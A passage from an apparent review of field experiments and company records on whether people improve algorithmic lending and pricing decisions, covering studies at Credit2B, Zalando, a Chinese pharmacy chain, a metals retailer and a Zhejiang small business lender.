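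The researchers worked with Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether firms will pay on time. The software gives each firm a score from 0 to 100 and uses it to recommend a credit limit. Most of the suppliers used this recommendation in the paperwork for approving credit. Some had to follow it strictly, while others could depart from it slightly or with a senior manager's approval.

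At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, a slider for adjusting the software's credit limit. The slider ran from "Conservative" to "Aggressive", with a marker in the middle at the software's limit. Credit staff were instructed to move the marker if they had private information about the customer. Moving it changed the limit in the credit report itself, so the report still satisfied the supplier's approval rules. Staff therefore had both a way to disagree with the software and permission to do so. Neither group of suppliers knew about the experiment.

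Nobody knows how often or how far staff moved the slider, because Credit2B's system did not save the adjustments. Costello and colleagues instead compared what each customer owed with the limit the software had recommended. Before the experiment, the two already differed by about 51% on average, so suppliers were not simply following the software even without a slider. After the slider was introduced, the gap grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers that had it than among those that did not. That is about $16,000 on a limit of $90,000, which is close to the average. In the first month, 99% of the suppliers with a slider increased their average gap by more than a fifth.

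Total lending did not change detectably. Staff made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores. If the software's scores had captured everything that mattered, this shift would have made their lending riskier.

To measure the effect on risk, Costello and colleagues compared changes over time in the two groups:

effect = (slider group after − slider group before) − (other group after − other group before).

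Suppose late payments fall from 20% to 16% among suppliers with a slider and from 20% to 18% among the others. The slider's estimated effect is a reduction of 2 percentage points, because the other 2 points of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

The researchers measured risk mainly by the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time and by the customers' credit scores from the agency Experian. Those scores did not use Credit2B's lending data.

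| Customers in Costello and colleagues' experiment | Effect of the slider on late payment | Effect on Experian score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | −13% | +2.8 points |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −18% | +3.9 points |
| Private firms with social media accounts | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Firms listed on a stock exchange | No clear effect | No clear effect |
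| Firms with many competing suppliers | +25%, weak evidence | No clear effect |

Staff improved on the software mainly for private firms that had no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. These firms leave little public information for software to use, but a supplier may know them well. The suppliers' notes contain soft information, such as a rumour that a customer had lost its own largest customer. Another note contains an email in which a customer's employee promised that the firm would pay eventually but admitted that it often asked him to wait a week before cashing his paycheck. Staff had written at least one comment about 18% of the customers for whom they departed furthest from the software, compared with 6% of the others.

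The slider seems to have worsened payment where many suppliers competed for the same customer. Staff may have accepted this risk to win business, since suppliers with a slider saw a 68% larger increase in orders. That estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that extends down to almost no increase. The data also covered only each supplier's total orders, so the researchers could not check whether the extra orders came from customers with many suppliers.

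Other features of the experiment call for caution. The researchers followed payments for only two months after the first month of slider use, and a late payment is not necessarily a loss. They did not register in advance which customer groups they would compare, which makes a chance finding more likely. A computer search for the most affected groups pointed to similar customers, but it examined how far suppliers departed from the software, not whether those customers paid. Costello sat on an advisory board of the company that runs Credit2B.

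### Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons

The slider let staff correct the software but didn't help them notice when it was wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested whether seeing an algorithm's rationale could help people notice its errors. In a field experiment, loan evaluators worked with an algorithm under four conditions, which varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale.

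Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the size of the advantage differed between the four conditions. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes.

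Evaluators found these cases partly by noticing what Wang and colleagues call "self-contradiction". For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant but list a steady income and a clean payment record among its main reasons. The evaluator can see that these reasons do not fit the recommendation without understanding the whole model. She can then review the file and decide whether to override the recommendation.

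Showing evaluators the reasons made their overrides more selective and more likely to be right, though they did not disagree much more often. As a result, they wrongly refused fewer good applicants without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. Lu gives the direction of these effects but not the error rates, so a lender can't use his account to estimate how many refusals it might avoid. The finding on refusals also depends on knowing which applicants would have repaid.

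Decisions got worse when evaluators overrode the algorithm too often. The review formula shows why this is likely when the algorithm is accurate. Suppose the algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. An evaluator who overrides 50 recommendations, 35 of which were wrong, corrects 35 errors and adds 15, reducing the total to 80. Another evaluator who overrides 300, 60 of which were wrong, corrects more errors but adds 240, raising the total to 280.

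Wang and colleagues also found that general differences in how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. A bank would therefore gain little by hiring reviewers simply because they think differently from its software. Reviewers need a way to tell which of the software's recommendations to doubt.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) also varied the amount of information and whether explanations were available, in an experiment at a large Asian microloan company. According to a summary in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), the experiment suggests that people can improve on software's work when they have the right amount of information and clear explanations. This supports the idea that explanations can help reviewers, but both studies come from the same small group of researchers.

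### When a banker has the final say on investment advice

Involving a person can also change how customers respond, even if it does not improve the decision. Yang and colleagues tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. As potential lenders, these customers wanted to know which borrowers would repay.

The researchers trained software on about a million past loans and asked 27 experienced bankers to assess ten loans each. The bankers saw the same seven facts that the software used. They first gave their own advice, then saw the software's risk rating and made a final recommendation. Each banker could earn €10 for a correct answer.

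The bankers' final recommendations matched the software's in 70% of cases. Their accuracy differed from the software's by 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The study included only 27 bankers and 24 different loans, so the researchers could easily have missed a small gain or loss in accuracy.

The researchers then gave customers at two branches money to invest. Each customer made an initial choice about ten loans, received advice and chose again. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the software alone, from a banker working with the software, or from the same banker without any mention of the software.

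Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew that a banker had worked on it, especially for riskier loans. Yet the banker's advice was no more accurate, since both sets of recommendations were right for seven of the ten loans. Mentioning the software alongside the banker made no significant difference. In a further online experiment, the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, but the researchers found no evidence that people followed the advice because they expected it to be better.

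The extra trust left the bank's customers better off financially because the advice was worth following. The same trust would have harmed them if the advice had been bad, which somewhat supports Ben Green's worry about false reassurance. The comparison with lending is imperfect, though, since a loan applicant can't ignore a refusal the way an investor can ignore a banker's advice.

### Why people lost to software in one trial and improved it in others

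The car lender's result is compatible with the finding that people can improve an algorithm's decisions. Jansen and colleagues compared underwriters with software, while Wang and colleagues also tested the two together. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 loans wrong and underwriters working alone get 150 wrong. If the underwriters corrected 30 of the software's errors and changed none of its correct decisions, only 70 loans would be wrong. The car lender's trial had no group in which underwriters corrected the software, so it can't show whether they would have improved its decisions.

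It is harder to explain why suppliers' staff did best with obscure firms while underwriters did worst with complex car loans, since software should find both difficult. The most likely explanation is that suppliers' staff knew more about their customers. A supplier deals with its customer regularly and hears about problems before they appear in the data. An underwriter who receives an application from one of 4,000 dealerships probably knows little beyond what is in the file. Indarte similarly asked whether software would do worse in small business lending, where soft information matters more.

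Incentives probably also matter. Underwriters offered risky borrowers better terms just below the 125% limit, and suppliers' staff seem to have relaxed credit for customers that other suppliers also wanted. Both groups may have used their discretion to win business rather than to predict repayment more accurately. Records from a Chinese small business lender fit this explanation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the lender's loan officers added more profit when they used soft information and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

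These results complicate the case for referral bands. Jansen and colleagues' measure of complexity resembles the uncertainty that triggers many referrals, and the underwriters trailed the software most on complex loans. A lender that refers every uncertain case may therefore send its staff the cases in which they are least useful. It would do better to refer cases in which someone can find out a fact that the software lacks, for example by telephoning the man with the severance payment. A case also deserves a closer look when the reasons contradict the recommendation.

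### Discrimination and appeals

None of the four experiments tested whether human discretion protects the groups that discrimination law covers. Lu describes the evaluators' decisions as fairer because they wrongly refused fewer applicants, but the applicants they did wrongly refuse could have come mostly from one group. Indarte pointed to research suggesting that algorithmic lending can increase racial disparities, so replacing people with software may not protect these groups either.

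The three lending experiments also leave out appeals. Staff used their discretion when they first decided on credit, not after a customer had complained. An appeal is a different task because the applicant can supply missing facts and the reviewer sees only people who chose to contest the result. The reviewer may also have to tell a colleague that the first decision was wrong.

A lender could run an experiment on appeals without denying anyone a review. It could randomly assign half of the appeals to reviewers who reread the file and half to reviewers who also telephone the applicant, then compare how many refusals each group reversed and how many of the resulting loans were repaid.

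## Field experiments on managers who override pricing algorithms

Human discretion is easier to test in pricing than in lending because a shop gets sales figures for every price it charges. The shop can apply its managers' price changes to a random set of products, block them for the others, and compare the profits.

Zalando, the online fashion retailer, has run two large experiments of this kind. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes both experiments and the firm's normal pricing process. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

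### A week of pricing at Zalando

A product goes on sale at full price. Software later sets a discount of between 0% and 70% and recalculates it every week. A forecasting model predicts how many units would sell in each country at each of 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks the discounts that should bring in the most profit from the available stock while meeting a revenue target.

The optimiser must stay within limits, including a maximum discount and a maximum week-to-week price change. These caps give staff time to notice a mistake, as calculated earlier, and keep the software away from prices for which it has little data. In *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, a lecture on Zalando's system, Gouttes (2024) gives the example of bestsellers. Zalando never discounts them heavily, while slow sellers get very large discounts. The model can therefore learn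 only from slow sellers when predicting how a bestseller would do at half price, and its prediction may be badly wrong. One remedy is to forbid discounts of more than 10% on the best products.

Category managers then review the software's prices, usually once a week, and override some of them. Each manager specializes in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may know about a new trend before it shows up in the data. They often step in because a product is selling badly and stock is piling up. They can only lower a price, so they cannot correct a discount that is too generous. They also choose a single discount for all countries, while the software sets one for each country.

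The overrides next go to pricing managers, who approve or reject them for each country in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's business constraints, not the individual prices. Customers can therefore see prices from overrides that only the category manager has examined.

During the period that Huelden and colleagues studied, overridden prices accounted for about 7% of daily price observations, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Products with overrides therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the full range. Managers tend to discount products that are already doing poorly, so this gap doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes.

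### Two experiments that blocked overrides

Blocking managers' decisions could have cost Zalando a lot of money, so the first experiment covered only the overrides that seemed least likely to help. The firm identified these by using its existing forecasts to compare expected profit margins at the software's price and the manager's price.

Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €40 and sells for €100 at full price. The software's price is €80, at which the forecast is 10 sales and a total margin of €400. The manager chooses €60 instead, at which the forecast is 16 sales and a margin of €320, so her override has a predicted cost of €80. If the forecast at €60 were 19 sales, the predicted cost would be only €20, and the override would rank higher.

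The first experiment used the bottom half of this ranking, about 32,900 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked overrides on a random subset of these products without telling the category managers. It randomised groups of similar products instead of single products because a shopper who found one pair of boots at full price might otherwise have bought a similar discounted pair. That would have exaggerated the difference between products with blocked overrides and the rest.

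The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, nearly all of Zalando's usual business. For 13 days, the company blocked every override in the treatment group, even those that looked promising.

| Effect of blocking overrides in Huelden and colleagues' experiments | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: overrides predicted to do badly | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
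| Second experiment: all products | −0.3% | −5.5% | No clear effect (−4%) | No clear effect (−4%) |
| Second experiment: products with overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | No clear effect (−13%) |
| – worse half of overrides, by prediction | +14% | −27% | −21% | No clear effect (+11%) |
| – better half of overrides, by prediction | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% rise is relative to the absolute size of the profit that the products would have made with the overrides, and half of the products would have made a loss. A change from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137 would count as a rise of 237%, so the figure does not mean that profit more than tripled. Still, the first experiment is strong evidence that these particular overrides lost money.

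Part of the damage probably came from applying a single discount to all countries. When Zalando blocked the overrides, discounts on the same product began to differ more between countries. A 40% discount on a boot might be right in one country but wrong in the other 11. The fault then lies as much in the procedure as in the manager's judgment. But choosing a discount for each country would multiply her work, and the average product category contains about 39,000 products.

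In the second experiment, revenue clearly fell only for products with overrides. When Zalando blocked overrides on those products, the data are compatible with anything from a 29% fall in profit to a 4% rise, so they don't show that overrides make no difference. Blocking the half of overrides predicted to be better reduced profit by 32%, so those overrides had been profitable.

The results for the worse half are less conclusive. This half corresponds to the kind of override that the first experiment tested, yet blocking it raised profit by only 11%, which could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues cite the smaller amount of data as one reason. The blocked discounts were also smaller than in the first experiment, since blocking them raised prices by 14% instead of 30%. A firm that used the first experiment to forecast its gains from blocking bad overrides might overestimate them.

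Both experiments were also short. A shop that sells 65% fewer jackets in a fortnight has more left to clear at the end of the season, and two weeks of profit figures may not include that cost. Those figures also would not capture any improvement in what the software learns from overrides, which is the longer-term benefit in the model that CRA summarised.

### A guardrail on the manager

Huelden and colleagues suggest that a firm should block overrides with a poor predicted result and allow the rest. This guardrail applies to the manager, whose decision takes effect only if it passes a threshold the firm set in advance.

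The idea looks circular, because the forecasts used to set the software's price are also used to judge the manager's. If the optimiser could always choose the price with the highest forecast profit, no override could look better than the price it replaced.

But the optimiser has to obey the caps. Suppose the forecasts favour a 50% discount, but the weekly cap limits the software to 30%. A manager who chooses 50% then sets a price with a better forecast than the software's own. Huelden and colleagues believe this explains the profitable overrides, in which a person's knowledge of fashion and a forecast based on sales data both support a price change that the cap prevents the software from making alone.

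That explanation is plausible but untested. Zalando randomised the overrides but not the caps, which applied to the software's prices throughout, so the experiments can't show how many losses the caps prevent or how much profit they cost.

Screening can also block useful overrides. A manager may know that a style is about to go out of fashion when the forecast does not account for it, and her override may rank low for that reason. The ranking worked on average, but it may become less reliable as fashions and forecasts change. A firm could keep checking it by letting through a random sample of low-ranked overrides, much as a lender can approve a sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

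Zalando has since changed how people steer the system. Previously, according to Gouttes, the optimiser had to meet the financial targets of 25 countries while it chose discounts for about 900,000 products. The calculation was slow, and sometimes no set of discounts could satisfy all the targets. In the newer version, a pricing manager sets one number per country to shift the balance between immediate revenue and long-term profit. The software calculates the discount for each product in that country separately.

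Managers can't observe this number in the real world, so they need a chart that shows the predicted financial result for each value. They still have reasons to intervene, such as a competitor's aggressive campaign or a football tournament that the data do not cover. But a badly chosen number now affects a whole country's prices, not just the one product a bad override would affect.

### Pharmacy managers and expensive drugs

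The headquarters of a large Chinese pharmacy chain normally set one price per drug for all stores, using quantitative tools and past sales. From September to December 2018, it let the managers of ten stores raise or lower the prices of 48 non-prescription drugs, within a minimum and maximum for each. The managers earned a commission on their store's revenue, so they had a reason to choose prices well.

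Liang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, compared these drugs with similar ones that headquarters continued to price in the same stores. For two months the managers changed little. In November and December they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7% on average, and unit sales fell by 7.5%.

The estimated 28.7% fall in revenue from these drugs is hard to reconcile with the other two figures, because a 5.7% higher price and 7.5% lower sales would together reduce revenue by only about 2%. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. The study also compared only 71 combinations of a drug and a store with 67 matched ones, and matching provides weaker evidence than Zalando's random assignment.

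The chain's price limits did not prevent the loss, because the managers could raise prices without exceeding them.

Managers used their local knowledge. Those with ten or fewer competing pharmacies within a kilometre raised prices more, as their customers had fewer alternatives. Yet sales fell sharply in these stores too. Customers could still travel further, buy online or put off treatment. The managers seem to have correctly identified where customers would tolerate higher prices, but raised them too much.

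Managers with more than 80 months at the company avoided significant losses but did not raise prices significantly or make clear gains. The experiment therefore gives no example of a group whose local knowledge increased revenue.

One of the researchers, Iris Wang, offers an explanation in Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024). A manager can see at once what a higher price adds to her margin, but she has to guess how many customers it will drive away. The researchers tested this online by asking people to price four products, normally priced from $4 to $48. Participants who had to click to see information about competition and price sensitivity raised prices more than those who saw it immediately.

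Wang suggests labelling products whose customers are especially sensitive to price. This would help managers make better decisions while leaving those decisions to them. In another online test, people also improved when they made repeated decisions and saw the results. Store managers rarely get such clear feedback, because sales change for many other reasons.

### Salespeople advised by a model of themselves

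A US metals retailer tried the opposite arrangement, in which salespeople set the prices and software reviewed them. The company sells aluminium and steel, cut to order, to businesses such as machine shops. Its salespeople price each request individually, often after talking to the client.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a separate model of each salesperson from her past prices. In simplified form, each model is

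usual margin = b₀ + b₁ × material cost + b₂ × order size + …,

where the weights b reflect how that salesperson has responded to each factor. Other inputs include the client's identity. The models did not use data on whether clients had accepted the prices, so they reproduced each salesperson's habits, including any bad ones, and did not search for the most profitable price.

A model that copies a salesperson's pricing can still do better than she does because it applies her usual rules every time, and she doesn't. She might charge more in the afternoon to make up for a bad morning, or give too much weight to a remark on the telephone.

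For eight working days, the retailer randomly chose which of more than 2,000 quotes would come with the model's recommended price. The salesperson could keep her original price, adjust it or accept the model's. The recommendations raised profit by $10.95, or 11%, per product line in a quote by drawing salespeople's prices closer to the model's.

The salespeople made the final pricing decisions throughout, but the experiment did not test what happens when people override a price that would otherwise take effect automatically. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer considered that version too risky for the business and simulated it instead, using an estimate of how likely clients were to accept different prices. In the simulation, expected profit was 4.9% higher when the models priced every quote than when the salespeople did. The gain was 7.8% when another program assigned each quote to either the salesperson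 or her model, depending on which was predicted to earn more. These figures depend on the demand estimate and are not directly comparable with the 11% from the experiment.

The program assigned salespeople more of the complex quotes, such as those with many items or special processing. It picked the cases in which it predicted the person would do better, unlike a referral band, which is based on the software's uncertainty.

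### New products in car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested the effect of letting merchants at car parts retailers override a data-driven tool when deciding which parts to stop stocking. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining products. The study concerns stock instead of prices, but it helps to explain which products benefit from a manager's judgment.

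New products have a short sales history, so software has little to learn from. For a mature product, the history may already reflect most of what a merchant knows.

A later experiment at a US car parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), had a better overall result. Merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to decide on stock, and profit was 4.92% higher than with automation alone.

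Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix explains when such an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. If ε is the software's error and η is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The middle term is the noise that any adjustment adds. The last term reduces the total only if merchants tend to adjust against the error, for example by lowering forecasts that are too high. In the experiment, the adjustments added about 2,360 to the variance and their tendency to offset errors removed about 4,130, so the forecasts became more accurate overall, even though many individual adjustments could have been wrong.

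Most of the improvement came from a small part of the product range. Adjustments cut the average squared error by about 60% for the 521 growing products, about 3% of the total, but made almost no difference for established products. The fifth of products that earned the most gross margin accounted for about 97% of the net increase in profit, while adjustments to some low-margin products lost money. The chain could have had nearly all of the benefit by asking merchants to review only that fifth.

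The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that changing a forecast is better than changing a decision. But there is reason to expect it, since a merchant may know that demand will rise without knowing how much extra stock to order. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, published in *Management Science*, describes eight experiments by Flicker (2025) that fit this explanation. Software that turned managers' forecasts into stock orders and corrected for their biases did better than either the managers' own orders or an algorithm alone.

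Zalando could try something similar by asking a category manager how far she expects demand for a jacket to fall. The optimiser could then choose a different discount for each country, which would avoid the main known flaw in the managers' overrides.

### Why private knowledge is not enough

Managers did best with growing products, complex orders and price cuts that the forecasts also supported. They did worst when they changed routine decisions or misjudged how customers would respond. The pharmacy managers showed that local knowledge was not enough, because they also had to know how much to change the price.

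People may also fail to distinguish useful knowledge from a hunch. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to settle at a fixed point between their own estimate and the algorithm's, whether or not they had valuable information to add.

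Suppose the software recommends €80 for a pair of shoes, the manager favours €60, and she always averages the two and charges €70. This may give her own view too little weight if she has just learned that a competitor charges €60, but it gives it too much if she merely dislikes the colour. In the experiments, telling people which facts the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from its recommendation. For example, a manager who knows that the software already accounts for competitors' prices has no reason to adjust for them again.

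Such help may matter more than extra time or authority. Hotel managers and the Zara managers studied by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, discussed in the next section, also had authority over the final price.

### What the experiments leave out about buyers

All four companies measured their own results, such as profit, revenue and sales. None of the experiments tested whether buyers were treated fairly, and higher profit can come at buyers' expense. Because Zalando's managers could only lower prices, blocking their overrides took discounts away from customers. In the first experiment, the affected products became about 30% more expensive. Discounts on the same item also varied more between countries, although Zalando does not personalise prices.

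The pharmacy chain's experiment failed because customers bought less. If they had kept buying the expensive drugs at the higher prices, revenue would have risen and the experiment would have looked like a success, even if some patients now struggled to afford their medicine.

At the metals retailer, a salesperson who realises that an order is urgent may charge more for it. The researchers counted the extra profit as an improvement. To find out whether the retailer treated clients fairly, they would also have had to compare what different clients paid for similar orders.

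## Records of deployed lending and pricing systems

Zalando's two experiments lasted about two weeks each, while a firm's ordinary records can cover years of work, including days when staff are tired, behind on their targets or dealing with someone from their home town. These records also show how people treat a system once they are used to it.

A firm's records contain only what it did, and firms rarely change one thing at a time. If a bank introduces new software and a new bonus scheme in the same month and defaults fall, the bank cannot tell from its files which change was responsible. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, so their results depend on their assumptions.

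### A Chinese lender that brought back loan officers

Chen and colleagues studied a small business lender based in Zhejiang province. Loan officers decided every application from 2016 to 2020, and software decided alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final decision, with advice from the software.

The company had two reasons for the change. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the software could no longer make up for high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of customers, for whom soft information probably mattered more. The study does not compare profits across the three periods, so the officers' return is not evidence that the software had been making bad decisions.

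A sales employee helps the applicant complete the form. The software then analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The company assigns the file at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the sales employee. The officer decides whether to lend and on what terms, and must write down the reasons and anything new that came up in the meeting.

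The officers lent more generously than the software recommended. On average, they approved credit lines of about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% for 25 months, while the software suggested 127,000 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months. The study covers 18,490 loans approved in 2024, 61% of which the software had recommended refusing.

### Putting a number on an officer's contribution

To measure what an officer added, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of the profit on the software's terms:

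contribution (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the software's terms) / amount borrowed.

Profit here is the value of all the borrower's payments, discounted at the rate at which banks lend to each other, minus the amount lent.

In one example, the software recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that the customer would have borrowed half as much with half the limit. The company would then have earned 3,491 yuan on a 50,000 yuan loan at the software's higher rate, so the officer's contribution was 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount actually borrowed.

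The result depends heavily on that assumption. The customer borrowed no more than the software's limit, so she might have borrowed the same 100,000 yuan either way. In that case, the loan would have earned about 6,982 yuan at the software's rate, and the officer's contribution would have been a loss of about 1%.

The researchers also made two assumptions about risk. They assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the software's terms. If the software had recommended refusal, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, but they based that loan's repayments on the actual borrower's. A default therefore lowers both sides of the comparison, so the comparison does not count the full loss against an officer who approves a bad borrower against the software's advice.

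Chen and colleagues reply that the company almost always recovered the money it lent. The company counts a payment delay of about ten days as a default. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 15,513 loans without such a delay, most of the results held.

With the main method, the average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan on the software's terms. The difference varied widely between loans. In a presentation of the study, Chen and colleagues reported that officers increased profit on 57% of the loans, which means they reduced it on most of the rest.

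### What helped officers and what misled them

The researchers sorted the officers' written reasons by topic with a language model trained on 2,000 notes that assistants had labelled by hand. Officers contributed more when they had written long notes, when an existing client or acquaintance had recommended the borrower, or when a note explained a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. One such explanation was that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished.

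| Circumstance in Chen and colleagues' study | Change in the officer's contribution, January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention the family's support | No clear effect | +0.79 points |
| Notes discuss the business's prospects | No clear effect | +0.47 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.57 | No clear effect |
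| Sales employee works in a remote area | −0.88 | No clear effect |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the software has already read | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | No clear effect | −0.60 |
| Working hours next to a public holiday | No clear effect | −0.85 |

The figures are percentage points of the amount borrowed. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, having an officer from the same province as the borrower cost the company about 1,570 yuan in the first half of the year. This is one of the study's more convincing results because the company assigned applications at random, so officers could not choose applicants from their own province. Sharing a province might have given officers useful private knowledge about borrowers, but any benefit was smaller than the cost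 of their leniency.

The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker. Chen and colleagues treat an officer's request for documents that the software has already read as a sign that the officer distrusts it. Some officers clearly did distrust it; one told the researchers that with more than ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model." But an officer might also request a bank statement because something the applicant said did not fit. Loans from other lenders also make a case complicated, and an officer can misjudge a complicated case without being averse to algorithms.

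Fatigue is also inferred from the time of day and the calendar. Its effects disappear if, as in the alternative calculation above, customers are assumed to borrow the same amount under a lower limit. The effects of home ties, remote areas and lagging behind colleagues remain under that assumption, so the study supports the warning about conflicting interests better than the one about tiredness. Together, these circumstances explain only about 3% of the variation between loans. Knowing them may help a company design its rules, but it isn't enough to judge whether a particular override was sound.

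### New targets in July 2024

Before July 2024, the company had no formal system for evaluating loan officers, and the number of approvals was an important target. A screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. From 1 July, the company evaluated officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months.

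Home ties and remote areas then lost most of their effect, and officers gained more from what they learned about families and businesses. However, lagging behind colleagues did more harm than before, and distrusting the software apparently did too. Working in the busiest hours also became harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who worried about defaults relied less on the software and found each decision more tiring.

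The new targets are a plausible cause, but no group of officers kept the old ones for comparison. At about the same time, the company also separated the loan department from the department that finds customers, which could have reduced the pressure to approve loans. The study includes only loans whose drawings had fallen due when the researchers collected the data. Loans from late 2024 had less time to reach that point, so the samples from the two halves of the year may contain different kinds of loan.

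### The applicants missing from the file

All these results cover only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping the files of applicants it refuses. Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their comparison. According to the company, officers rarely refuse anyone the software would accept, so the missing cases would mostly be applicants both would refuse. Nobody can check this in the records, and the officer and the software could both be wrong to refuse an applicant.

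The approved loans include loans to thousands of people whom the software would have refused, so they provide repayment histories that lenders usually lack. The company rarely lost the money it lent, so most of these borrowers must have repaid at least what they borrowed. This suggests that the software's refusals included many good customers. However, the officers chose the most promising of the refused applicants, and the loans to these applicants were less profitable than those the software had also approved.

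The company's collection methods also make repayment a poor measure of whether a loan suited the borrower. If a customer stops paying, collectors may contact her relatives and business partners to pressure her, and she cannot file for personal bankruptcy in China. A son's promise to help is worth more to a lender that can call him later. Officers gave customers lower rates and larger loans, which many probably welcomed, but the profit figures do not show how many borrowed too much.

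### Automation and Black-owned businesses in the United States

The Chinese records contain no comparison between ethnic groups. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied racial gaps in the Paycheck Protection Program, through which US businesses got emergency loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the federal government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had little reason to reject a business over the risk of default. This removes the most common explanation for unequal lending.

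Researchers estimated in a 2021 working paper that Black-owned businesses were about 12 percentage points more likely than similar businesses to get their loan from an online lender with automated processes. Small banks lent to them least. When small banks automated their own procedures, they lent more to Black-owned businesses, and the increase was larger in places with more racial hostility.

Howell and colleagues attribute the change partly to less human bias. Automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks serve customers farther away, which could help Black-owned businesses even if no employee had discriminated. Differences in how people applied, their existing bank relationships and fraud did not fully explain the results. But banks chose when to automate, and a bank that wanted new customers might have made other changes at the same time. Many borrowers had not stated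 their race, so the researchers estimated it, partly from names.

The software in this study mostly replaced people who processed paperwork. It did not have to predict who would default, because the government carried that risk. An ordinary lender's software has to make this prediction from credit histories that already differ between groups. The study therefore supports reducing unnecessary human discretion in handling applications more than it supports automated credit scoring.

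### The people around a German credit decision

A file may record that someone overrode a system without showing how they reached that decision. The Humboldt Institute's study of German consumer lending provides some of this missing information, but it relies on what people told the researchers and does not measure the results of their decisions.

Züger and colleagues began with published research and a roundtable of 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, research and consumer groups. They then interviewed 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included debt advisers, lawyers, and staff of Schufa and the supervisor BaFin. After each round, they redrew a map of the people and systems involved and used it to look for anything that might influence a decision.

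They expected to find one person checking one recommendation. Instead they found managers who set the rules, IT staff who programmed them, and two groups who worked directly with the results. To describe these people's work, the researchers started from nine roles that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price had identified in 2023:

- Front-desk advisers have an interface role. They help applicants enter their finances correctly, because input errors can sink a sound application. They also have a corrective role when they notice a mistaken recommendation.
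- Risk analysts have a resilience role. The term originally meant taking over when a system breaks down, but Züger and colleagues extend it to yellow-light cases, in which nothing has broken down.
- Both groups can handle special cases, a role the researchers added to the list. An employee recognises that the system has no suitable way to process an application and decides it by another route.

One banker described a home loan for parents on parental leave. He would not have expected the bank to grant it, but an employee understood their situation and processed everything manually. Bankers can also use this discretion to refuse people. A financial researcher told the interviewers about a lender that would reject an application with good figures if the employee had a bad feeling about it, although this was more common for property loans than for consumer loans.

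Online applications may shift some of this work to the customer. Several interviewees complained that the forms had no space for unusual circumstances. Without an adviser, someone like the man with the severance payment may have nowhere on the form to explain why he has no income.

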